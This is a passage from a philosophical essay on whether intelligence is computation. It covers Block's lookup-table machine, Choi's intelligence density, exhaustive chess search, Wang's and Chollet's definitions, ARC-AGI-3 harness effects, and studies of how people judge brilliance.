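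Block first made the behavioural definition as strong as he could. The usual Turing test depends on a judge, and judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He used the word "capacity" to include people who can't or won't show their intelligence, such as someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

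He then argued that even this definition fails.

- A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour.
- In some of these conversations, one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team with enough time could in principle list them all.
- A simple machine could use the list to reply sensibly to anything. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the questioner's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.
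- The machine therefore has the capacity that the definition requires.
- But the machine is not intelligent. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

It follows that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Block calls the second conclusion psychologism.

He defends the claim about the toaster with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the reply back onto the first, and so on. He looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't notice that the grandmasters are really playing each other. In the same way, if the machine makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation.

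One objection is that people write every program, so this reasoning would credit all machine intelligence to the programmers. Block replies that a program with general methods for learning and solving problems would come up with answers its designers had never thought of. Its intelligence would therefore be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents did a great deal to produce it.

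Borrowing can't be the whole explanation, though. Block allows that the list could conceivably come into existence without any programmers. The machine would then not be repeating anyone's answers, but it would seem no more intelligent than before, so it must lack something in its own workings. Block calls this "richness" of information processing. He suggests it may have to do with applying abstract principles, and he admits he can't say much more. He doesn't think he needs to, since anyone can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better definition.

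Block's conclusion excludes at least one way of producing behaviour but leaves room for many others, and it does not require intelligent beings to have brains like ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

All this supports McCarthy's use of the word "computational", which makes the process part of the definition. A definition that mentions only the ability to achieve goals can't exclude the conversation machine, which achieves every conversational goal anyone sets it. But "computational" doesn't exclude the machine either, because searching a list is also a computation. A full definition would have to specify which computations count, and McCarthy left that open.

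Block's verdict is less convincing for another of his machines. This one starts from the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a philosopher's body and calculates how they will all move, to work out what her fingers would type (Block assumes Newtonian physics for convenience). Block thinks the machine only calculates trajectories and does no philosophy. But unlike the list, it works out each reply from general laws and can handle questions nobody foresaw. If her brain computes, an accurate simulation of its particles has states that correspond to every step of the brain's computation, and those states change in the right way when the questions change. Someone who accepts the identity claim should probably call this machine intelligent, though extremely inefficient. Unlike his verdict on the list, Block's verdict on this machine gives anyone who shares it a reason to doubt the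 identity claim.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build the list

Block considers an estimate that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones. On that estimate, the list would need 10^1500 entries. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers much shorter exchanges of 100 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible sequences. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10^320 entries.

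Block suggests that the programmers could save space by limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could also arrange the list as a tree with one stored reply to each remark, so that conversations with the same opening share a single copy of it. These savings are huge but nowhere near enough. A vocabulary of 850 words reduces Choi's 10^400 to about 10^293, and if only the questioner's 50 sentences can vary, Block's 10^1500 falls to 10^750. Block is more hopeful about a machine that only has to match an ordinary person, who misreads questions, gets bored and rambles. A smaller tree and some of Weizenbaum's tricks might be enough for that.

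Stuart Shieber has calculated the longest Turing test that a machine using only stored answers could pass. His earlier estimate relied on the age of the universe, and *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) shortened it by accounting for communication time. In a blog post about the article, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at a few seconds and says he assumes only the laws of physics.

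Block had already replied that size makes no difference to his argument. If "intelligence" just means the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity must be a contradiction, not merely impossible to build. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, where the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. Even if the laws of physics forbid this, he says, human psychology could be the same under different laws.

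This seems right as a reply about the meaning of the word. But people who test a system usually want to know about that system, in the actual universe. Suppose a woman multiplies pairs of 20-digit numbers that a stranger picks at random, and gets them all right. She could conceivably have memorised every product, but there are about 10^40 such pairs, so anyone watching can conclude that she has a method. Similarly, a machine that talks sensibly for an hour can't be working from a complete list, although it might still be using some other shortcut. So in practice Block's example doesn't undermine McCarthy's view that a machine that passes the Turing test is intelligent, though it would if that view were taken as a definition.

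In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out a strange consequence of appealing to size. Suppose we say that the list doesn't think because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but that a compact program with the same behaviour does think. Then the difference between exponential and slower growth, which computer scientists use to sort hard problems from manageable ones, would also separate things that think from things that don't.

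Block had considered a similar definition, which requires sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. He objected that human brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful, in which case the definition might exclude us. He also noted that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded his main point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

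### Intelligence density

Choi expresses the difference between a list and a method as a number, which he calls intelligence density:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

S is the system, N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs, and C(S) is the length in bits of its program and stored data, excluding scratch paper and other working memory. Two outputs are independent if having either one barely shortens the shortest program that produces the other.

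A multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 10 has 100 entries. At about 7 bits each they take up 700 bits, and the base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, so the density is roughly 0.0095. A table for the numbers 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries, which need up to 14 bits each. The table is now 200 times as long, but the logarithm has only doubled, to 13.3, and the density falls to about 0.0001. (Choi allows 7 bits an entry and prints 0.00005, although his own figures give about 0.00019. The density falls sharply on any of these figures.)

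Long multiplication needs only the small table and some rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying. Choi allows 100 bits for the rules, which makes 800 bits in all. There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 6.6n, so the density is 6.6n/800. That is about 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.83 for hundred-digit numbers, and it keeps rising because the method stays the same length. Strictly, the number of independent outputs is a little lower, since 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 have the same answer, but that doesn't affect the trend.

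Choi says that a system *knows* a domain, such as multiplication, if its description stays the same length while the number of its independent outputs grows without limit. If the description has to grow with them, the system only *memorises*. On Choi's measure, a version of Block's machine with 10^400 replies of about 1,300 bits each has a density of about 10^−400. Choi and Block therefore agree about the machine, and Choi's measure also depends on what is inside it. Part of Block's "richness" might then be the repeated use of a few rules on inputs that nobody has listed.

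Some of the measure's results are odd. A circuit that adds two numbers of a fixed width needs about twice as many parts when the width doubles, so its density stays constant, and Choi concludes that it computes addition without knowing addition. A program that repeats whatever anyone types is a worse problem, because it is shorter than any program for multiplication and its outputs are as varied as its inputs. Its density is therefore higher than a multiplication program's, and also grows without limit. Few people would call it the more intelligent of the two, though Choi could say that it knows how to copy.

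Density also doesn't measure success. Choi treats correctness separately and describes a system that generalises wrongly as poorly calibrated, not unintelligent. McCarthy's definition requires a system to achieve goals, so density could at most supplement it by distinguishing successful systems that use a method from those that rely on a list of stored answers.

### Chess by exhaustive search

A short program could in principle play perfect chess. It would follow every legal line of play to the end of the game and then work backwards, assuming that each side makes its best move. If each position has about 30 legal moves and a game lasts 40 moves on each side, the program would have to examine 30^80, or about 10^118, games. McCarthy wrote that a program needs to look at 200 million positions a second to beat a world champion by brute force and known reliable rules of thumb. Even at 200 million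 whole games a second, the exhaustive program would need about 10^102 years to choose its first move.

The density of this program is excellent because C includes the program's length but not its running time. Choi counts a chess engine as knowing chess because the same engine could play on larger and larger boards. The exhaustive program has the opposite fault to Block's machine, which needs an enormous store but does very little work for each reply. Choi recognises that systems can trade storage for work. For example, people memorise 3 × 4 = 12 instead of adding 3 four times, which makes their description longer but their answers quicker.

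The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed counting time by adding the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, the intelligence test based on letter sequences, uses a measure of this kind. For chess, this adds far too little for exhaustive search. The base-2 logarithm of 10^118 is about 392, so a search of 10^118 steps would add only about 392 bits, the size of 49 characters of ordinary text, even though it would run for about 10^92 times as long as the universe has existed.

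A chess clock is stricter, because the exhaustive program would run out of time and lose every game. McCarthy's phrase "in the world" has a similar effect, because most goals in the world have deadlines. Legg and Hutter left time limits out of their definition, but Pei Wang replies in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that every intelligence test he knows of has one, stated or implied. He adds that people don't usually think it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is essentially what Hutter's ideal agent AIXI does. Deadlines seem a better way to account for time than a penalty for every step, because they exclude a program only when its slowness would make it fail.

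Actual chess programs look at a tiny fraction of the possibilities and do meet the deadline. But McCarthy wrote in 2007 that they played at grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player has, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He thought that a computer's need for a lot of computation to do as well as people shows that its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. He complained that competition had taken over from science in computer chess, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for races.

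This is consistent with defining intelligence as computational, because the ability to compute is different from the amount of computation done. If a clerk looks for a name in an alphabetical list of a million by starting at the top, she will read about 500,000 names on average. Her colleague opens the list in the middle, sees which half the name must be in, and keeps halving, so he needs at most 20 looks. He is more able, though he does far less computation. But a low number of steps doesn't prove ability, since Block's machine can find its next reply by following a single branch of its tree.

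McCarthy's main example was Go. Human players divide a Go position into parts, analyse each part, then consider how the parts affect one another. Programs at the time did not, and they played very badly. He expected research to overcome this "scandalous weakness" sooner or later. In 2016 David Silver and colleagues reported in *Nature* that DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the European champion while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its match against Kasparov. This fits McCarthy's prediction that better mechanisms would need less search. However, AlphaGo learned which moves to consider from human games and from playing against itself, and this training took a lot of computation. Its designers understood how to make a program learn Go, but that doesn't mean they understood the mechanisms that a Go player uses.

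### Definitions that require learning

Neither a list of stored answers nor an exhaustive search improves with practice. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Resources are insufficient when the system has limited speed and memory and new tasks with their own deadlines may arrive at any time. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no perfect procedure for a task, which will often happen if tasks can be about anything. The system then has to rely on past experience, which may mislead it.

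Wang judges adaptation by the attempt, not by the result. A shopkeeper who orders more umbrellas after three wet summers is adapting, even if the fourth summer is dry and she loses money. Wang differs greatly here from Legg and Hutter, who count only the reward.

Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be "having a constant and invariant ability". In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he calls a system instinctive if it always gives the same solution to the same problem, as conventional programs and many simple animals do. By this standard, a sorting program has no intelligence, however useful it is. McCarthy, by contrast, thought that programs that perform impressively using only well-understood mechanisms should count as "somewhat intelligent".

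Wang also says that intelligence is fundamentally different from computation, but by "computation" he means a repeatable process in which a predetermined algorithm turns each input into its output. His reasoning program, NARS, runs on an ordinary computer, and each of its steps follows an algorithm. But it may never handle a whole problem the same way twice, because its memory has changed in the meantime and other tasks are competing for its time. If the output of a computation may depend on internal states as well as on the input, everything NARS does is computation. Wang therefore disagrees with McCarthy about which computations are intelligent, but his argument doesn't show that intelligence is anything other than computation.

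In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin argue for giving success more weight by describing two kinds of intelligent system that Wang might leave out. A "resilient expert" has so much knowledge and so many back-up methods that it hardly ever runs short. Their example is a bee, which navigates using landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light when the sky is overcast, and a running track of its own speed and direction. A "fragile genius" does something remarkable but copes badly with shortage, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself.

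The composer is the weaker example. No known procedure produces a dazzling symphony, so he works with insufficient knowledge whenever he composes, and his trouble with meals shows only that he adapts in one area and not in another. The bee is a harder case for Wang. He could say that evolution did most of the adapting and that the bee navigates mainly by instinct, since he restricts intelligence to adaptation within a single system's lifetime. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't fit how we judge people. If a person knew as many ways to get home and never got lost, we would call her a clever navigator without asking when she had learned them.

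A similar doubt arises about learning in general. A chess master who can form no new long-term memories after an illness will never learn another opening, but she can still find excellent moves in positions she has never seen. Wang might reply that she adapts during each game, and that seems fair. The case suggests that intelligence doesn't require lasting improvement, as long as the system can work out something new when it has to.

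*On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, proposes a definition that includes both success and learning. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Roughly, Chollet credits a system for the skill it reaches on each task and for how far the task differs from what it has met before, then divides this by the sum of its built-in knowledge and its experience. Suppose two people with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. The first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet divides by knowledge and experience because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough of either, and the skill is then little evidence of the system's ability to generalise. Block's machine is the extreme case. It scores zero because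 its makers built in every reply, which leaves it nothing to generalise to.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet also designed puzzles to test his idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

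The foundation says people can solve all the games. In its launch figures, the best AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 0.37 percent.

A model's score on such a test can also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Suppose a model scores 60 percent with a standard harness that favours no company, but 100 percent with one that its developer built to manage its context (the material available to the model at each step).

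It is unclear whether the 40-point gap would measure the model's computation or that of the engineers who built the harness. If the harness only helps the model keep track of what has already happened, it is like the paper that most people need for long multiplication, who still do the multiplying themselves. In that case the lower score understates what the model can do. The harness also makes the comparison with people fairer, because human players bring their own memories to the games. But a harness could also contain hints from its engineers about what to look for. Part of the success would then come from their intelligence, as Jones's chess comes from the grandmasters'.

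Testing a much weaker model with the same harness could help to separate these possibilities. If it scored nearly as well, the harness would account for most of the score. If it still failed, the harness would at most help the stronger model use an ability that the weaker one lacks. Either way, the 100 percent would be a score for the model and the harness together. McCarthy's definition can apply to that combination or to the model alone, just as it can apply to a rich man with or without his hired analysts.

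Even a perfect score would not give a value for Chollet's measure, because the test counts the actions a player takes within a game but not the training that came before it. Developers train today's leading models on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and part of what looks like quick learning in a new game may come from that training. People bring a childhood of handling objects and playing games, as well as whatever evolution built in, and nobody knows how to measure these in the same units as a training set. A rise from below 1 percent to 60 percent would be good evidence that models had become much better at learning unfamiliar games in few actions, but it wouldn't show how efficiently they had acquired that ability.

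## What everyday judgements of brilliance show

Several of the objections so far depend on what people would ordinarily say. Most readers need no definition to agree that a machine with a list of stored replies is no cleverer than a toaster, or that a gift of ten billion dollars makes nobody more intelligent. Defenders of the identity claim can appeal to ordinary judgement too, by starting with the people everyone calls brilliant. Their argument goes like this:

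1. People call someone brilliant for working things out faster, further or more accurately than others can.
2. Working things out is computation.
3. What the clearest cases of brilliance have in common is what "intelligence" means.
4. So intelligence is computation that succeeds.

The second premise is disputed, though it sounds like a truism. Anyone who works out a restaurant bill gets from what she knew to something she didn't know. But a computation has to follow a rule, and people disagree about whether human reasoning always does. Someone who thinks mathematical insight goes beyond every algorithm will reject the premise, and the argument contains no reason for him to change his mind.

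The third premise is doubtful for a different reason. Every swan that medieval Europeans had seen was white, but "swan" never meant a white bird. Similarly, brilliant people might all be good at working things out even if that isn't what "brilliant" means. We need cases that separate working things out from the other things people might be praising, such as good results, a good memory, quick speech or natural talent.

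### The chess master, the slow thinker and the wit

A chess master who announces mate in six fits the first premise well, because she has seen further than her opponent and the game proves her right. But "working out" may be a misleading description of what she does. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported that when players thought aloud over chess positions, grandmasters looked hardly further ahead than strong amateurs but picked better moves to look at. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds. Their master could put about 16 pieces back correctly and their beginner about 4, but the master lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

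Masters therefore recognise much of what weaker players have to calculate. Recognition also turns an input into an output. If the brain does this by a rule, recognition is a form of computation, and the masters' reliance on it does not refute the second premise. But people who praise a master for calculating may be praising a well-stocked memory that she can apply to positions she has never seen.

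Charles Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he had "no great quickness of apprehension or wit", unlike clever men such as Thomas Huxley. Few people would rank Huxley's intellect above Darwin's for that reason. The first premise covers both men because its wording is "faster, further *or* more accurately". But a quick thinker and a deep one may then have very little in common, perhaps only that each outdoes most people at some kind of thinking. Whether a single ability lies behind both is a question for research on test scores.

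Wit depends on speed more than any other kind of cleverness does. A reply that gets a laugh when it comes within two seconds would get none if the speaker thought of it on the way home. If listeners learn that he rehearsed the line and steered the conversation towards it, they will think less of his wit, though the line is just as funny, because they had given him credit for finding it on the spot.

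People can also misjudge brilliance. In *Beyond Smart*, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2021) suggests that what wins in conversation depends on the company. Mere aggressiveness wins at the bottom, quick-wittedness in the middle, and something closer to actual intelligence at the top. If so, some talkers owe their reputation for brilliance to confidence, and their admirers would stop calling them brilliant if they knew.

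### Mice in mazes

Good thinking usually leads to good results, so everyday praise rarely shows whether people are crediting the thinking or the result. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, separated the two by showing people short animated films of a mouse looking for a treat in a maze. The mouse knows the layout of the maze but not where the treat is, and every square it hasn't seen is equally likely to contain the treat. A sensible mouse visits the rooms in an order that reveals the most squares for the fewest steps, but a foolish mouse may still find the treat sooner by luck.

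Kryven's doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence* (2018), gives a small example of how the model mouse decides. A maze has 20 open squares. From the top left corner the mouse can see that 10 of them are empty, so each of the other 10 now has a 1 in 10 chance of containing the treat. The mouse can go east or south. It values each direction by adding up the chances for the squares it would reveal that way, with each chance multiplied by 0.7 for every step it takes to get there. East comes to 0.148 and south to 0.093, so an efficient mouse goes east.

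The films also needed inefficient mice, and the researchers gave them three kinds of flaw.

- A mouse with *decision noise* picks each direction with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the direction's value and τ (tau) sets how erratic the mouse is. In the example, a mouse with τ = 0.01 goes east about 99.6 percent of the time, and one with τ = 0.1 only about 63 percent of the time.
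- A *forgetful* mouse gradually loses track of the squares it has checked, and goes back to them.
- A mouse with *prior knowledge* starts out with a correct belief about where the treat is. Viewers had no way of knowing this, so it looked like a lucky guess.

The researchers hypothesized that viewers infer which combination of flaws most probably produced the mouse's path, then rate the mouse by how well a mouse with those flaws would do over many mazes.

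In the first experiment, 12 people at the University of Waterloo watched 30 films, all of which ended with the mouse finding the treat, and rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. In the second, 30 people did a similar task online with 40 films, about half of which stopped after the mouse chose a room but before it found anything. The table gives average ratings for the complete films used in both experiments. Its last two columns divide the online participants into two groups, explained below.

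| Mouse | Waterloo (12) | Online (30) | Strategy group (19) | Outcome group (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient and lucky | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Efficient and unlucky | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Decision noise | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Prior knowledge | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Decision noise and prior knowledge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Erratic control | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

At Waterloo, luck made almost no difference to an efficient mouse's rating. A mouse that went straight to the treat on a hunch scored about 0.8 points lower than an efficient one, even when the efficient one had to search the whole maze. Forgetful mice were rated lower still, at 3.0 or below. A ranking of the mice by the quality of their strategy explained 54 percent of the variation in the ratings. The number of moves and the number of returns to squares already visited together explained 32 percent.

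The online participants as a group did not follow this pattern, because they were using two different standards. A clustering program given only their ratings separated 19 people who judged by strategy from a smaller group who relied on surface cues such as path length. The larger group rated efficient mice about equally whether they were lucky or not, while the smaller group gave lucky mice 4.9 and efficient but unlucky ones 3.3. When a film stopped early, the larger group still rated a good choice of room slightly above a bad one, by 3.6 to 3.3, while the smaller group saw no difference.

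The participants also explained how they had decided. Two readers sorted these explanations independently, and all eight people whom both classified as judging by outcome were in the smaller cluster. This match between the explanations and the clusters is better evidence for the split than the ratings alone.

The first experiment had only twelve participants, and Kryven describes it as an initial study to test the design. She also reports that the online ratings as a whole do not support the hypothesis that people judge by efficiency. When she reanalysed them using each film's average rating, the gap between lucky and unlucky efficient mice was no longer statistically significant. The experiments show that many people judge by strategy more convincingly than they show how common such people are.

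In a later experiment in the thesis, 94 people searched mazes and then rated replays of other people's searches. They rated efficient searchers highly whether or not those searchers were lucky. Among the unlucky searchers, they rated the efficient ones 1.4 points above the inefficient ones. But they rated inefficient searchers who got lucky almost as highly as efficient ones. Kryven also found that people who planned well themselves were more likely to judge others by their planning.

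*Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with the maze task. Participants used both the plan and the outcome as signs of intelligence, and they still judged the plan when they didn't see the outcome. How much weight someone gave to each was related to cognitive reflection, the ability to check a tempting first answer. In a standard test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

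The researchers conclude that people judge the plan when they have enough context and mental resources, and judge the outcome when they don't. On this account, people use the outcome as a substitute for evidence of good thinking, much as an employer who can't follow an engineer's calculations may look at whether her bridges stay up. Kryven and colleagues suggest that even the outcome group in 2016 might have attributed the mouse's luck to an invisible skill, such as a sense of smell. They also suggest that some people simply believe that the lucky deserve their luck.

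The experiments support the first premise insofar as many participants gave credit for a good plan that turned out badly. They can't show that planning is all there is to intelligence, because only planning and luck varied. Participants had to rate each mouse's intelligence without any information about other abilities, such as understanding a proof, comforting a friend or choosing a better goal than a treat.

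### The student who memorised the answers

A mouse could also follow an efficient path because somebody had taught it the route. Viewers would rate it as highly as a mouse that had worked the route out, because the two would look exactly alike. Similarly, a student who has memorised last year's answers will get perfect marks if the examiners set the same paper again. But once her teacher finds out, he stops calling her brilliant at anything except perhaps memorising.

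*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2025) tested this reaction by showing people the programs that controlled an agent. Online participants, most of whom had never programmed, first learned a simple language for steering a robot through a maze. They then watched pairs of programs run on the same maze and chose the better program in each pair. The two programs differed in only one respect.

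In the first experiment, about 200 people chose the program that reached the goal in fewer steps 96 percent of the time. When both robots behaved identically, they chose the shorter program 89 percent of the time and the one that could solve more other mazes 62 percent of the time. In a second experiment, which used many more pairs and analysed the answers of 323 people, the corresponding figures were 88, 66 and 62 percent.

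The preference for wider use, the one that bears on the memorising student, is modest. This may be because people found it hard to tell from the code which program would solve more mazes. When Bigelow and Ullman put that question directly to a separate group, only 63 percent of choices were right. But the two groups' choices did not match closely from pair to pair, so the people who chose the better program may have been judging something slightly different, such as how complicated a maze each program could solve.

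These results suggest that ordinary people share Block's view that the process matters as well as the behaviour. They also favour the two things that increase Choi's intelligence density, a short description and a wide range of inputs. But Bigelow and Ullman asked which program was better, and "better" doesn't always mean "more intelligent". A cook, for example, may prefer the shorter of two recipes without thinking it took more intelligence to write.

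### Dase and the decline of calculation

Zacharias Dase, born in Hamburg in 1824, gave public exhibitions of mental arithmetic. He multiplied two 8-digit numbers in his head in 54 seconds, two 20-digit numbers in six minutes, and two 100-digit numbers in eight and three-quarter hours. Ordinary long multiplication of two 100-digit numbers requires 10,000 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. If Dase used something like it, he averaged one of these multiplications about every three seconds.

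Dase understood very little mathematics. A colleague of the astronomer Heinrich Schumacher spent six weeks trying to teach him the elements, without success. Carl Friedrich Gauss, the greatest mathematician of the time and a superb calculator himself, wrote to Schumacher about Dase and remarked that a strong memory for numbers and real skill in calculating don't always go together. He thought a practised calculator with pencil and paper could have done the 100-digit multiplication in about half the time. Gauss did see a use for Dase, and encouraged him to extend the existing tables of factors into the millions.

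Dase worked things out faster, further and more accurately than almost anyone alive, so by the first premise he should be clearly brilliant. People called him a wonder, but those who knew him didn't think he was intelligent. The best reply is that he could compute only a narrow range of things. He couldn't follow a proof in Euclid, which also requires getting from some statements to others. If intelligence is computation that succeeds on many kinds of problem, he was exceptional at only a small part of it. This reply keeps the conclusion but gives up the idea that more and faster computation always means more intelligence.

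Dase's gift might have impressed scholars more a century earlier. The historian Lorraine Daston's *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994) describes how eighteenth-century philosophers counted calculation among the highest activities of the mind, and how it had come to be seen as drudgery by the early nineteenth century. Part of this history is a 1790s project in which Gaspard de Prony organised the production of enormous new logarithm tables for the French government like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people turned these into simple steps, and between sixty and eighty workers added and subtracted. Charles Babbage, who drew on Prony's example in designing his calculating engines, reported that nine-tenths of these workers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

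Machines have since had the same effect on other tasks. In a 1979 book, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted a saying he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." He also guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought.

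One explanation is that people learned something about the tasks. They had believed that nobody could multiply large numbers or play grandmaster chess without a good general mind, because the two went together in the people they knew. Prony's workers and Deep Blue proved them wrong. On this reading, Hofstadter rightly changed his mind about what chess requires, but still meant the same thing by intelligence.

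The less flattering explanation is that people want intelligence to be something only humans have, so they stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence whenever a machine masters it. If they would do this with every task, then nothing a machine did could convince them, and we learn nothing about the machine from their refusal to call it intelligent.

How people judge humans who are good at a task should help to tell these explanations apart. Someone who learns that a task needs little intelligence should think less of the people who are good at it. This happened with calculation before there were any practical calculating machines, so a wish to keep machines out can't be the whole explanation. But the workers who took over calculation were badly paid and had little schooling, and the task may have lost prestige because of who was doing it.

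Chess is a harder case, because people still call grandmasters brilliant. This could be a double standard, but we should also expect it if people credit the method, since a grandmaster can't search as Deep Blue did and has to find good moves in some other way. The maze experiments and Bigelow and Ullman's results make the second interpretation plausible, though it doesn't justify every withdrawal of credit. Anyone who relies on it has to say, before the next machine arrives, which method would count.

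### What else people include in intelligence

Brilliance is an extreme, and people may have a broader idea of intelligence in ordinary life. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) reports three experiments, which Sternberg and his colleagues later published as a journal article. People in a college library, outside a supermarket and at a railway station first listed behaviours typical of intelligence or of unintelligence. Experts and laypeople then rated these behaviours. Finally, people read descriptions of imaginary characters and judged how intelligent each one was. Experts and laypeople had similar ideas of what an intelligent person is like, and they used these ideas to judge themselves and others. People whose descriptions of themselves were closer to the ideal intelligent person tended to do better on an IQ test.

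According to the review article *On Human Intelligence*, the ratings fell into three groups: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included admitting mistakes and being on time for appointments.

Conceptions of intelligence also vary between cultures. In 1997, Yang and Sternberg found five factors in the conceptions of Taiwanese Chinese people, including knowing when to show one's intelligence and when to hide it. In 1994, Chen found only three factors in Chinese conceptions: nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory. The review suggests that the two results may have differed because of the studies' samples, methods or dates. Chen's result complicates the case of the memorising student, because some people evidently do count a good memory as part of intelligence.

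Sternberg and Kaufman note in *Human abilities* that other cultures do not always share the Western emphasis on quick thinking. In a 1974 study in Uganda, Mallory Wober found that villagers associated intelligence with words such as "slow" and "careful", while more Westernised groups associated it with speed.

Defenders of the argument can reply that social competence also involves working things out. A hostess who notices that two guests are about to quarrel, and moves one of them before either is aware of it, has made a prediction and acted on it. This reply seems right for reading people's moods but less convincing for punctuality. A list of typical behaviours also doesn't separate what intelligence consists of from what intelligent people tend to do, just as someone describing a typical doctor might mention a white coat. The lists therefore don't refute the third premise. They do show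 that it needs an independent way of choosing the "clearest cases", because a defender who picks only chess masters and physicists has decided in advance what the cases will have in common.

### Who gets called brilliant

People also apply the word unevenly. For *Expectations of Brilliance Underlie Gender Distributions across Academic Disciplines* (2015), Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues surveyed 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines at American universities. One question was whether being a top scholar in the field required a special aptitude that can't be taught. The more strongly the members of a discipline believed this, the fewer women took doctorates in it, with a correlation of about −0.6. Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn objected that differences in the fields' mathematical demands could explain the pattern, and the original researchers disputed their analysis. In 2016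 Daniel Storage and colleagues counted the words "brilliant" and "genius" in some 14 million student reviews of teachers. They also found fewer women, and fewer African Americans, in fields where the words were common.

The association of brilliance with men starts early. In 2017 Lin Bian, Leslie and Cimpian reported that five-year-old American girls were about as likely as boys to pick someone of their own sex as "really, really smart". By six or seven, girls had become less likely to do so. They still expected girls to get better marks at school, so even small children seem to distinguish being smart from getting good results.

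Prejudice in how people apply a word like "brilliant" makes the argument's evidence less reliable. A list of people "everyone calls brilliant" will leave out some who worked things out just as well but didn't match people's image of a brilliant person. The prejudice doesn't change what the word means, just as a biased referee doesn't change the meaning of "offside".

Chia-Jung Tsay and Mahzarin Banaji found another influence in *Naturals and Strivers* (2011). They told professional musicians about two pianists of equal achievement, one who had shown early signs of innate talent and one who had shown early signs of motivation and perseverance, and played a clip of each. Both clips came from the same performance. The musicians said that effort mattered more than talent, but they judged the "natural" more talented, more likely to succeed and more worth hiring. The preference appeared again in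 a second experiment, among experts but not among people without musical training, and in a third, where each participant heard about only one of the pianists.

These musicians were crediting something other than what they heard. That may not have been entirely irrational, since Chollet's measure would also give a higher score to a pianist who had needed less practice to reach the same standard. The musicians may have been roughly estimating how easily each pianist would learn the next piece. It would still be odd that they claimed to value effort more. Chollet's measure should also give a lower score for a head start at birth, whereas the musicians treated it as a merit.

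### Graham and Valiant

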